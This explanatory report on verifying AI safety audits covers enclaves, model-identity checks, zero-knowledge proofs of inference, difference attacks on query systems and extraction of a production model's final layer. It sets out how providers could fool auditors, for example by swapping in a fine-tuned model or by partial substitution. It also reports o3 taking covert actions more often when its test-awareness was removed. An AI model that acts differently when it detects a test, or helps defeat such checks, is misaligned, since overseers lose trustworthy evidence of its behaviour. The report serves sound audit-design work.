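Asad and colleagues describe an odd division of trust in SEV-SNP. A customer doesn't need to trust the cloud company's software, but has to trust the company not to tamper physically with the machine. This is sensible for an ordinary customer, because a cloud company has little reason to attack its own clients and would lose a great deal if caught.

In a safety audit at the provider's own data centre, the company being audited has physical access to the hardware and may have a motive to misuse it. A company that spends tens of millions of dollars on training a model can easily afford the $1,000. The manufacturers' guarantees do not cover this case.

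An enclave would still be useful there because it keeps the provider's staff from accidentally copying the auditor's questions into a log and catches mistakes such as loading last month's version of the test. To cheat, the provider would have to tamper with a server on purpose. That would probably involve several employees, any of whom might disclose it, and the company could hardly explain it as an oversight. This may be enough for an audit meant to find errors, but an audit meant to rule out deception needs a stronger safeguard.

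One remedy is to put the machine in a data centre that belongs to neither side. The auditor must then check that the attestation reports come from that data centre, because a key extracted from one Intel chip can sign forged reports on any computer. A provider could buy a single server, extract its key and pretend to be running the test in the neutral data centre. Chuang and colleagues therefore recommend checking the machine's location or, more strictly, accepting reports only from a list of specific chips known to be in secure places. AMD's usual signing key makes such a list possible because its certificate identifies the chip. Some cloud companies prefer an alternative key that hides the chip's identity, so an auditor would have to ask for the usual one.

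Moving the machine to a neutral site also shifts some of the risk to the provider. Its weights would leave its own building, and although they would be encrypted, anyone who carried out one of these attacks at the site might be able to read them. Providers that rent their computers already accept some of this risk. A provider that keeps its best model entirely in its own data centres would be taking it on for the auditor's benefit, and might reasonably ask who would be responsible for the site's security.

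## Verifying which model the code runs on

Suppose the auditor with 2,000 questions about dangerous viruses receives an attestation with a valid signature and the hash she expected. Her program is running unaltered, but the hash covers only the software that the enclave started with, and this software then loads the model's weights from a disk. The provider has put a version of the model there that no customer will use, fine-tuned to refuse anything about viruses. Her program scores the replies correctly and reports usable help on 4 questions, or 0.2%. The version that customers use would have helped with 120, or 6%.

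Model identity is the question of whether the model tested is the same as the one deployed or described. It involves three separate claims:

1. The provider used the same weights throughout the test.
2. The provider serves those weights to its customers, or to its own staff if the audit concerns internal use.
3. The surrounding system is also the same, including the hidden instructions, the filters, the tools and the reasoning budget (how much working text the model may write before it answers).

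An auditor does not always want the third claim to be true. She may ask for a version without filters to find out what a model can do. She then needs to know exactly how the tested system differs from the public one, so that she can describe her result correctly.

### Versions that only the testers saw

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which visitors enter a prompt, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for models that handle images. The Arena did not require companies to release every version they tested, and nothing guaranteed that a ranked version was the one available through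 the company's public API.

Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even when the versions are equally good, because every score contains some luck. If s₁, …, s_N are the measured scores of N equally good versions, then for N of at least 2:

`expected value of max(s₁, …, s_N) > expected value of any single score`

Singh and colleagues entered one model twice without telling the organisers. The two copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. The gap was within the margin of error, but a company that can keep the higher score still moves up the table. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059.

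Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard and had complained that one of its models appeared too rarely. They disclose this, and they counted Meta's versions using data they collected on the site. The Arena allowed private testing, so the companies did not break its rules. An auditor could face the same problem with a provider that never swaps a file during a test but chooses carefully which version to submit.

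### Committing to one file

The simplest remedy is for the provider to publish a hash of the weights before the test begins. The enclave then reports the hash of the weights it loaded, as in the Cambridge prototype for attestable audits. If the two hashes match, and the software loads the weights only once, the auditor knows the provider used the same file throughout the test.

In the virus example the hashes might still match, because the provider could have published the hash of the tame version. It could also commit to 27 files and decide afterwards which one to call its model. Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena publish every score permanently and limit each company to a few private versions at a time, for example three. An audit could be stricter and require the provider to name one file before anyone sees a result.

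Hashes also change with differences that may not matter. If a provider serves a quantised copy to save money, the copy has a different hash even if it behaves almost identically to the original. The provider then has to commit to each format it serves, or prove that it derived one from the other.

### Attested serving

A provider can connect the audited file to live traffic by running its public service in enclaves too. The customer's software requests an attestation report when it connects, and sends data only if the report contains the audited file's hash. This is good evidence for the second claim, at least for that connection. If the report also covers the hidden instructions and filters, it supports the third claim as well.

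*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured the slowdown with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on one H100 GPU. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protected service produced 943 tokens per second instead of 971, a loss of about 3%. With a single request, the loss was about 15%. Speed is therefore not a serious obstacle for a model of that size. Cai and colleagues see adoption as the main difficulty, since providers need the right hardware and have to disclose enough of their software for outsiders to interpret the hash. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds that this kind of GPU attestation does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

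Attested serving protects only people who check the attestation. A provider could attest the servers that auditors use and send everyone else to unattested ones. Auditors should therefore connect through ordinary customer accounts. Better still, customers' software could check the attestation by default. The servers will often be in the provider's own data centres, so the physical attacks on enclaves are a concern here too.

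### Comparing the answers

An auditor can also look for a substitution by comparing text from the audited model with text from the public service. She can't rely on the replies being identical, even if the models are the same. When Cai and colleagues turned off random sampling and sent 100 queries to several commercial services, the replies never exactly matched those from their own copies of the models. They attributed the mismatches to differences in hardware and software.

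Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, instead test whether two sets of replies come from the same probability distribution. In their main design, 25 prompts each contain the start of a Wikipedia passage, and the model has to continue it for up to 50 tokens. The auditor collects about 10 continuations per prompt from a reference copy and 10 from the API, or 250 from each source. She measures the similarity of two continuations of the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token. She then calculates:

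`D = similarity within the reference set + similarity within the API set − 2 × similarity between the sets`

Each term is an average over pairs of continuations. If both sources run the same model, continuations from different sources should be as similar as continuations from the same source, and D will be close to zero. To judge whether D is too large to be due to chance, the auditor can shuffle the continuations between the two sets many times and recalculate D each time. If the real value is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, she concludes that the sources differ.

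With 250 replies from each source, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical alteration, such as quantising the model, about three times in four. It also had a better than even chance of detecting a model fine-tuned for only 42 small training steps, even when the training data were computer code and the test used Wikipedia. This is encouraging for safety audits, because training a model to refuse questions about viruses would probably shift its answers on other subjects too.

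Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine companies that sold access to Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave replies that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. The test cannot show why they differed, and the cause could equally be a wrong setting or an undisclosed cheaper model. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of its services passed. The paper discloses this connection and states that none of the companies saw the work before publication.

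The auditor of a closed model has no reference copy to compare it with. Code sent to the provider could solve this problem fairly well. The auditor's program could collect text continuations from the audited model inside the enclave, while she collected others for comparison from the public API as an ordinary customer. Releasing 250 short continuations about Wikipedia topics would pose little risk to the provider.

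### How a substitution escapes the tests

A provider that swaps models for only some requests is much harder to catch. If it replaces a random share r of replies, the expected value of D falls to r² times its value under complete substitution. At 20%, the test has to detect a difference one twenty-fifth as large. Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of the original model's replies with replies from a quantised version and found that the test did no better than chance. On smaller models, its power stayed below 20% even when every reply came from the quantised version. Because this is far below Gao and colleagues' median, an auditor should measure the test's power on her own model before trusting a pass.

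*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reports higher power than earlier methods under partial substitution, but its test is for open-weight models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the test from Gao and colleagues to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. The test flagged one service's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 as different from the official ones. The paper warns against treating a pass as proof of faithful serving, since the test covers only the prompts in the sample.

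Honest services can also fail the test. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), providers choose their own sampling settings, default instructions and software, usually without documenting them, and in a simple comparison these choices can look like a different model. A safety auditor would want to know about different hidden instructions anyway, but she can't tell from the test whether they caused the failure.

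A determined provider might also recognise the test. Ten requests containing the same Wikipedia fragment would look odd, and the provider could send them to the audited model while answering all other requests with a different one. The auditor can make her prompts look more like ordinary traffic. But if she suspects that the two versions differ only on viruses, she has to ask the public service about viruses, and should use questions she is willing to reveal.

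### Proving the result without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. For an audit, the statement could be that a model whose weights match a published hash gives a certain output for a certain input. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), South, Camuto and colleagues, including OPAL co-founder Alex Pentland, built a system for proving such statements about many kinds of model.

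The provider converts the model into a circuit, a long list of equations that all hold only if every step of the calculation is correct. It then runs the model normally on the test questions and records the inputs and outputs. For each question, it uses the secret weights to generate a proof, which the auditor can check quickly without seeing the weights. With a further proof, the provider can combine the results into a score without revealing the individual answers.

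This works without an enclave, so the auditor does not have to trust a chip maker or worry about who owns the building. But it has been very slow. South and colleagues tested a language model with only 250,000 parameters, and proving that it had produced a single token took 46 minutes.

Proofs have since become much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper proposes a faster protocol that opens only some of the calculation for checking, but its proofs include some of the model's weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that this model produced a response. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) describes another system and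 compares it with FlashProve.

| System | Model | Length of text | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | One new token | 46 minutes | Yes |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion | One run | 6.5 minutes | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds, averaged over batches of 24 | Yes |
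| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No |

The times come from different hardware, but FlashProve and Sable each need only one GPU. At FlashProve's rate, the auditor's 2,000 questions would take about five hours if each question and its reply fit into 1,024 tokens. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one new token, which is enough for a multiple-choice answer. An optional mode checks every token of a longer reply, but by a looser standard. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times. Proving all of a provider's traffic at that overhead would be very expensive, but proving the replies in an audit is affordable.

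Proofs for a sample of live replies can also help check whether customers are getting the audited model. South and colleagues suggest letting customers challenge a provider to prove a past reply. If the provider used another model for a share r of replies, n random challenges will all miss the substitution with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. At 20% substitution, 14 challenges would catch it about 95% of the time. This works only if the provider can't know in advance which replies people will challenge, and if failing to produce a proof counts against it.

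### What a valid proof leaves open

FlashProve and Sable both produce proofs for a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, because floating-point arithmetic gives slightly different results on different machines. In a test on Wikipedia text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5 chose the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's version differed from its original at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of text, according to Solberg. Unless the provider serves the whole-number version to customers, the proof covers a model that is similar but not identical to the one they use. Small differences may hardly affect an average score, but they could matter for a rare dangerous answer.

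Song proposes avoiding this by proving samples of the calculation that the provider's ordinary software performed. The provider would commit to its weights, hidden instructions, number formats and sampling rule, which would help considerably with the third claim. Safety filters that run as separate models would need their own commitments.

However, the default settings are much too lenient for a safety audit, because a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. Song chose this threshold to catch providers that save money with cheaper models, and estimates that lowering it to a tenth would make proving take about 6.6 times as much computation. The main demonstration also used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

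*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) stresses that even a perfect proof ties a result only to the weights the provider committed to, not to any outside reference model. Nor does a proof keep the auditor's questions secret from the provider, which has to process them to generate it, so a double-blind test would still need an enclave or something similar. Sable is unsuitable for closed models for another reason, which is that about 20,000 of its proofs would, by Solberg's estimate, leak a model's weights.

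### A model that changes every week

Providers often have good reasons to update a model, such as blocking a newly discovered way around its safeguards. But *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that regulators assess a model at the start and then assume the API will keep serving it. If the provider updates its model weekly and the audit takes a month, customers will be using a newer version before the auditor finishes.

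A provider can commit to every version fairly easily. *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026) reports that FlashProve takes about 39 minutes on one H100 to commit to its 400-billion-parameter model. With a dated public list of these commitments, anyone could count the versions added since the audit, but they could not tell from the commitments alone whether the changes were important.

Someone therefore has to test the new versions. The auditor's code is well suited to this because the provider has already approved it and can rerun it each week without another review. The auditor can't repeat her exploratory work that often, but she and the provider could agree in advance how large a change in the score should trigger a new full audit.

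The auditor also needs to notice updates that the provider does not announce. *Log Probability Tracking* describes a method that can detect a single step of fine-tuning if the API returns token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses the same problem for an ordinary user of a black-box API. Both compare a service's current outputs with its earlier ones, so the auditor doesn't need the weights. A detected change could come from new weights or only from new hidden instructions, but it gives her a reason to ask for the current hash.

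### A model that recognises the test

Comparing hashes would not have exposed Volkswagen's cheating, because the cars ran the same software in the laboratory as on the road. Similarly, o3's weights did not change in Apollo Research's experiment, but the model took covert actions more often after researchers deleted its speculation about being in a test.

An identity check cannot show that a model behaves as well in public use as it does in an audit. A successful check establishes that the weights and the surrounding system respond to any given input in the same way in both settings. But the audit measures average behaviour over the test questions, while the risk to the public depends on average behaviour over ordinary requests. If the model can distinguish the two kinds of input, these averages can differ by any amount. A zero-knowledge proof would only confirm that the model gave the well-behaved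 answers during the audit.

Sending code could even make an audit easier to recognize. A program that asks 2,000 questions about viruses, with no earlier conversation and no tools, does not look much like a customer. One remedy is to replay real customer conversations inside the enclave and have the model rewrite the last reply. This requires the customers' permission or strong privacy protection, and the auditor has to trust that the provider has not left out the awkward conversations.

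Identity checks still help the auditor interpret her findings. If customers report dangerous answers that never appeared in the test, the provider might have swapped the model, or the model might behave differently when it detects a test. Once she has good evidence that customers are using the same weights and surrounding system she tested, she can rule out a swap and look for differences between her questions and theirs.

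## What the answers give away, and what is lost by restricting them

Suppose an analyst wants to find out whether one telephone customer, Amina, visited an addiction clinic on Tuesday. She knows that Amina lives in the northern district and was the only person from there whose phone used the airport mast at 6 a.m. on Monday. She asks the operator two questions:

1. How many customers from the northern district were near the clinic on Tuesday?
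2. How many of those customers had not used the airport mast at 6 a.m. on Monday?

The answers are 412 and 411. Each is a count of hundreds of people, but the difference between them is Amina, so the analyst learns that she is in the group. If both answers had been 412, the analyst would have learned that she was not.

This is called a difference attack. *QuerySnout* (Creţu, Cully and Houssiau, 2022) traces the idea to 1979. The attack is a problem for the Answers premise because a provider can approve every result separately and still give away a secret when the results are combined.

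### Group sizes and noise

A minimum group size does not stop the analyst. It would block the direct question, whose answer is 0 or 1, but the counts of 412 and 411 are both large enough to pass.

The operator could add a small random number to each answer. If the system released 409 and 415, the analyst would learn very little. But if the system draws a new random number every time, she can repeat each question many times and average the answers.

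Diffix, a commercial system that sits between analysts and a database, uses "sticky" noise to prevent this. It calculates the noise from both the wording of each condition in the question and the exact set of people who match, so the same question always gets the same answer. Diffix also suppresses counts below about four people. Its designers believed that analysts could then safely ask as many questions as they liked.

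Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018) showed in *When the Signal is in the Noise* that the noise itself reveals the secret. If Amina was not near the clinic, the two questions match the same people, so most of the noise is identical and cancels when the analyst subtracts one answer from the other. If she was there, the two groups differ by one person and much less of the noise cancels. For a first question with k conditions, the variance of the difference (a measure of its spread) is 2 in the first case and 2k + 2 in the second. The analyst can collect several such differences, using a different known fact about Amina each time, and check which case fits them better.

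A stronger version of the attack adds redundant conditions, such as "not aged 15" in a database of adults. These change the noise but not the group of people selected. Gadotti and colleagues tried this on synthetic phone records for two million people, assuming that the attacker knew six facts about each target. The attack correctly inferred whether the target had used their phone at another given place and time in 91.3% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. On other data, a version designed to use fewer questions needed at most 32 per person, so a fairly strict limit on the number of questions would not have prevented it.

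Diffix's designers replied to the first version of the attack that real datasets rarely meet its assumptions. A later, stronger version checks whether most of its assumptions hold. De Montjoye, who helped design OPAL, took part in the research on these attacks, and the French development agency that paid for OPAL's pilots supported it.

Finding such attacks by hand takes experts a long time, so Creţu and colleagues automated the search. Their program, QuerySnout, starts with random sets of 100 questions and tests them on practice databases where the secret is known. It trains a simple classifier to predict the secret from the answers, keeps the sets that work best, changes them slightly and tests again. Against Diffix, the resulting attacks were right in 78% to 80% of cases when the attacker had a dataset similar to the real one, and in 88% to 92% when the attacker knew the whole real dataset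 except for the one secret. With ten questions instead of 100, an attacker with similar data was right 69% of the time.

*QueryCheetah* (Stevanoski, Cretu and de Montjoye, 2024) made the search 18 times faster and found ways around the patches Diffix's designers had added. The latest version of Diffix avoids the known attacks of this type by forbidding conditions in questions altogether. Stevanoski and colleagues say this drastically reduces its general usefulness.

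All these attacks require a system that lets analysts write their own questions. OPAL offers a limited set of vetted algorithms, one of the defences Gadotti and colleagues recommend. They also suggest watching for suspicious series of questions and making them slower or more expensive to ask, though this would also hinder an honest auditor, as in the overcharging example.

### Differential privacy and its budget

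Attackers can also use outside knowledge. *A Bayesian Approach to Membership Inference for Statistical Release* (2026) describes attacks that draw on known correlations between characteristics in a population. An operator cannot foresee everything an attacker might know, so it helps to have a guarantee that does not depend on the attacker's knowledge.

Differential privacy is a guarantee of this kind. Let M be a program that answers a question with some randomness, and let D and D′ be any two databases that differ in one person's record. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible answers:

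`Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]`

In other words, changing one person's record can make any result only slightly more or less likely. The number ε (epsilon) limits the size of that change. Suppose the analyst knows every record except Amina's and thinks Amina is equally likely to have visited the clinic or not. After seeing the answer, the analyst can be at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε) sure either way. That is 52.5% if ε is 0.1, 73% if ε is 1 and more than 99% if ε is 5.

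For a simple count, the system can do this by adding random noise with an average size of 1/ε. At an ε of 0.1, answers are off by about 10 on average, which hardly matters for a count of 3,159 people travelling between two cities.

However, the privacy losses add up. A hundred answers with an ε of 0.1 each can reach a total of 10, which guarantees almost no privacy. The operator therefore needs a privacy budget, a maximum total ε after which the system stops answering. Operators find it hard to stick to a budget. According to Stevanoski and colleagues, an Amazon service for sharing data and a LinkedIn tool for advertisers both reset their budgets every month, which can eventually undo the guarantee.

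### What counts as a record when the secret is a model

Some material in an AI audit, such as usage logs and parts of the training data, consists of records about people. Minimum group sizes and differential privacy work about as well for these records as for telephone records.

The weights are different because the provider wants to protect all of them together, and a single weight is not worth hiding. If the whole model counted as one record, the formula would require every answer to be almost equally likely whichever model the provider had loaded. A dangerous model and a harmless one would get nearly the same score, so the audit would be useless.

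A provider therefore has to accept that a good audit reveals something about its model. It can try to limit what else the answers reveal, but the history of token probabilities shows why this is difficult.

### What token probabilities reveal

Just before a language model produces a token, it has condensed the text so far into a list of h numbers, called the hidden state. The number h is the model's width. The final layer multiplies this list by a table of weights, W, to get one score for every token in the vocabulary:

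`scores = W × hidden state`

The software then turns the scores into probabilities. Meta's first LLaMA models had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens but a width of only 4,096 to 8,192, so a few thousand numbers determined all 32,000 scores.

Someone who collects more than h complete lists of scores will find that each further list is a combination of earlier ones. This reveals the width, and also W, except for an unknown mixing of its columns. Similarly, if three sliders together control a hundred lamps, the lamps can only show mixtures of the same three patterns. A person who watches the lamps for long enough can work out that there are three sliders, and a good deal about how they are wired.

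Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, did this to commercial models with OpenAI's permission. The API returned only the five most likely tokens, but its logit bias feature let users raise the scores of tokens they chose, so the researchers could bring every token into the top five in turn. Extracting the whole final layer of two older models, ada and babbage, cost less than $20. Finding the width of one version of GPT-3.5 cost less than $200, and OpenAI confirmed the width was correct.

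The researchers knew of no obvious way to get beyond the final layer, because the rest of the model is not a single multiplication. They also saw no immediate practical consequences of learning that layer. According to their web page, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google and OpenAI had restricted queries that combine logit bias and token probabilities by early March 2024, which makes the attack more expensive but not impossible.

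Some providers still return token probabilities in limited form. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's APIs returns them for up to 20 tokens at a time, and Alibaba's Qwen models for up to five. Even these limited probabilities can reveal minor details of a model. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues needed only 20 probabilities from a single request to tell which of four number formats a model used. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) uses token probabilities to recover hidden prompts, but it assumes that the attacker can obtain many more probabilities for each token of the reply.

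Withholding the probabilities would deprive auditors of a way to detect very small changes to a model. In 2025, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* found that only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities.

Complete probability lists could also help establish which model produced an answer. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) shows that a model's lists all lie on a particular ellipse in a space with thousands of dimensions. The ellipse distinguished even two successive checkpoints of the same model. There is no known practical way to forge such a list for a large model without access to its weights. A trusted third party could therefore check the source of an answer, but the provider would first have to share the details of the model's final layer.

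### How much has to leave

A model with 500 billion weights, stored in two bytes each, takes up a terabyte. If the provider limits each answer to one megabyte, copying the weights would take a million answers. The auditor's 2,000 virus questions, with one pass or fail mark each, produce only 250 bytes, so even malicious code that encoded part of the weights in those marks could leak no more than that.

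Raw activations take up far more space. For one layer with a width of 10,000, the activations for a million tokens come to:

`1,000,000 tokens × 10,000 numbers × 2 bytes = 20 gigabytes`

Fifty releases of this size would contain as much data as the weights. If a provider allowed that many, limiting the volume would do little to protect the weights, and someone would have to check what the files contained.

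An auditor can often avoid this by analysing the activations where they are. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, describe how Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, tried this in an enclave with GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters. The enclave made the analysis about a third slower. Most of the slowdown came from the way the analysis tool made the model run, and McCann-Sayles and Verma expect a better design could reduce it. Their company supplied the enclave software, so they have an interest in the result.

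Limits on output volume protect the weights better than they protect trade secrets, because a trade secret can fit into very little data. Two bytes can hold a model's width of 10,000, and two bits can show which of four number formats it uses. The 250 bytes of pass and fail marks could carry both facts. McCann-Sayles and Verma note that even the size of the weights or of the code that runs the model can be highly sensitive. The provider therefore has to check what the auditor's code calculates as well as how much it sends out.

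Distillation needs only the model's replies, so any limit should also cover the whole audit. Ideally, it would cover all audits of the same model, since two auditors could pool the replies they collect.

### Four failures in ten thousand

Restrictions on answers can also hide what the auditor is looking for. Suppose she asks 10,000 questions and the model gives dangerous help on four of them, which may be the most important finding of the audit. A system with a minimum group size of 10 would suppress that count. If the system returns zero for suppressed counts, as Gadotti and colleagues assumed Diffix would, she might report that the model never failed.

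Noise would be no better. At an ε of 0.1, the average error of 10 would swamp a count of four.

Even an exact count of zero failures leaves the true failure rate uncertain. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, which is roughly 3/n when n is large. The table compares this bound with what the auditor could conclude from other answers.

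| What the auditor learns from 10,000 trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| No failures | About 3 in 10,000 |
| Exactly four failures | About 9 in 10,000 |
| Fewer than 10 failures | About 16 in 10,000 |

If the auditor is told only that there were "fewer than 10" failures, she has to allow for nine. For a model that never failed, this makes her upper bound on the failure rate about five times higher than if she had been told the count was zero, so the rule also puts honest providers with safe models at a disadvantage.

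At a rate of 3 in 10,000, a service that received a million such requests a day would give 300 dangerous answers a day. The bound also assumes that the trials are independent. If the auditor wrote 100 questions and made 100 slight variations of each, the model might respond the same way to every variation of a question. In the worst case, she would have only 100 independent trials, and finding no failures would give a bound of about 3 in 100.

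When the auditor wrote the questions herself, the replies are not about any customer, so the provider has little reason to apply a minimum group size and can release the exact count. Usage logs are harder to handle, because four dangerous conversations in a log may belong to four real people. A vetted reviewer could read these conversations inside the provider's systems and report what went wrong without identifying anyone.

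### Scores or transcripts

A count of four failures is still not enough, because scoring software can raise false alarms, as Lamerton and Roger's automated judge did. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 2,500 would produce about four false alarms in 10,000, so all four failures might be false alarms. Somebody has to read the four replies, and preferably a random sample of the rest in case the software missed any failures.

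Transcripts can also help explain a result. Unlike a total, they can show that the model misunderstood a question or wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested.

The provider and the auditor could agree on one of three release rules.

| Release rule | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Totals only | Very little information leaves | The auditor cannot check the scoring |
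| Reviewed excerpts | The auditor can read some replies, and the provider can remove trade secrets | The provider sees some of the test and could hold back the worst replies |
| Results seen only by the auditor | The auditor can read everything and the questions stay secret | The provider cannot inspect what leaves and has to rely on the auditor's security |

Totals are enough when both sides already trust the scoring, as with multiple-choice questions. They are a poor choice for a new test, or one where a few failures decide the result.

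Reviewed excerpts work better if the provider does not choose them. The two sides could agree in advance that the program will select every failure and 100 random passes. If the provider withholds any replies, the auditor should at least learn how many and why. Reviewing excerpts still exposes some of the questions, so the auditor would have to replace those before the next audit.

The method in *Double Blind Evals* lets the parties choose who receives the results. In one test of a Gemini model, staff at AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, decrypted and judged the responses themselves. OpenMined reports that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

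Giving an auditor the model's full replies probably does a provider little harm if the model is already on sale. Ten thousand replies of 500 tokens each come to roughly 20 megabytes of text, and any customer could buy that much. The provider has more reason to worry about exposing hidden reasoning or a version without safeguards, because competitors cannot buy these. Some replies may contain dangerous instructions, which the auditor has to store securely.

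A provider that never sees the four dangerous replies will find it hard to fix the fault or to point out that the auditor has misjudged them. The auditor could show the provider those four questions and replies after the test. The four questions would then be useless for future tests, but the other 9,996 would stay secret.

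## Pilots of remote audits, from recommender systems to Gemini

PySyft, OpenMined's open-source software, is the closest thing to a working OPAL for AI. Besides EleutherAI's query of a closed training set, outsiders used it to study two recommender systems in 2023, try out an enclave with an old public language model in 2024, and test one of Google's Gemini models in 2026.

### How PySyft handles a question

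OpenMined's tutorial goes through an audit of a user log from GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The model's owner starts a server and loads the real log, a table of prompts and replies, along with a mock table that has the same size and columns but invented contents. The auditor can download only the mock.

The auditor writes a Python function that rates how toxic the replies are, and checks that it runs on the mock. She then sends it to the owner and asks to run it on that one log. The owner reads the code, can try it on the mock, and may ask for changes. If the owner agrees, the function runs on the real log and she downloads the result.

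In the tutorial's code, the owner runs the function, looks at the real result, and then accepts the request by depositing that result on the server. The owner can therefore see the result before deciding whether to release it, and nothing in this version would stop a dishonest owner from depositing a different number. OpenMined says that the auditor has to trust the owner not to fake or swap the log. It describes this as the simplest of five set-ups, and the more elaborate ones add verification.

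PySyft gives an analyst more freedom than OPAL does, because she can write almost any Python program instead of a function that processes one customer's data at a time. But PySyft doesn't come with an ethics committee, so in the simplest set-up the owner alone decides what to allow.

### Recommender systems at Dailymotion and LinkedIn

In March 2019 a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook. The leaders of New Zealand and France responded with the Christchurch Call, in which governments and online companies promised to act against such content. They also agreed to look at whether recommendation algorithms steer people towards it.

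*OpenMined*, an entry in the British government's collection of AI assurance techniques, describes the project that followed. New Zealand, the United States, Microsoft and Twitter backed OpenMined to develop PySyft for this purpose. By November 2023, OpenMined had installed PySyft at LinkedIn and at Dailymotion, a French video platform. Four outside researchers had used it to send queries by then.

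The researchers analyzed records of what the algorithms had recommended and did not run the algorithms themselves. Dailymotion's data linked each video's title and tags to how heavily the algorithm recommended it, according to Beers and Toner. LinkedIn provided about 70 million rows on what it had shown to users, according to OpenDP, whose software the project used for differential privacy. One researcher first produced basic statistics on both datasets so that the others could plan their questions.

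OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* summarises the researchers' questions: how LinkedIn distributes job postings across industries, how Dailymotion's algorithms treat suggestive videos, and which of the two platforms spreads its recommendations more fairly. On Dailymotion, the top 10% of videos received 75% of recommendations, while LinkedIn spread its recommendations more evenly. Beers and Toner add that Dailymotion did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

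None of these findings is about terrorist content, which was the reason for the project. That is understandable in a first trial, but it means the trial did not test whether a company would approve a question with a potentially disastrous answer.

The project put the OPAL model into practice on private data. Beers and Toner report that the arrangement avoided an extensive legal review because the researchers never saw the records. However, the researchers could not check that the records were complete, so they had to trust the companies, as OPAL's analysts have to trust a telephone operator.

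The government entry concludes that privacy, security and intellectual property are "no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight of AI. That conclusion is too strong, because the evidence comes from only two platforms, both of which volunteered statistics from their logs. The entry also warns that PySyft was not yet ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's help.

It also states that PySyft automatically enforced a privacy budget set by each company. OpenMined's *Getting Started with Differential Privacy in PySyft* describes a looser arrangement, in which researchers and data owners choose their own method and both track the budget. Anyone planning an audit of usage logs would need to settle which arrangement applies.

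### GPT-2 in an enclave

A log contains only the questions that users asked. To test a language model for dangerous knowledge, an evaluator has to ask it new questions, and may want to keep them secret. OpenMined tried this in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a rehearsal with public material. GPT-2 replaced Anthropic's secret models, and five rows from CAMEL Biology, a public question-and-answer dataset, replaced the institute's secret tests. Each organisation had its own PySyft server with real and mock versions of its material. The enclave ran in Microsoft's Azure cloud on an AMD processor with an Nvidia H100 GPU.

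A researcher wrote the evaluation code using the mocks and submitted it with rules about its inputs, its outputs and when it could run. Anthropic and the institute each read and signed the code without seeing the other's data. They could also check the enclave's attestation. The model and the questions were then sent to the enclave over encrypted connections. The enclave ran the code, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

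With everyone on the same call, agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Only 1 minute and 11 seconds of this was spent moving the data, running the model and returning the result. Beers and Toner give a looser figure of under two hours for the evaluation. Trask and colleagues also meant to measure how long each organisation took to get permission to take part, but they report no figure. Getting permission probably took much longer than half an hour.

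The trial protected the questions and the weights but little else. Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code, and the researcher could see the model's whole architecture. These disclosures don't matter with GPT-2 but could in a real audit. Five questions are also far too few to measure what a model knows about biology.

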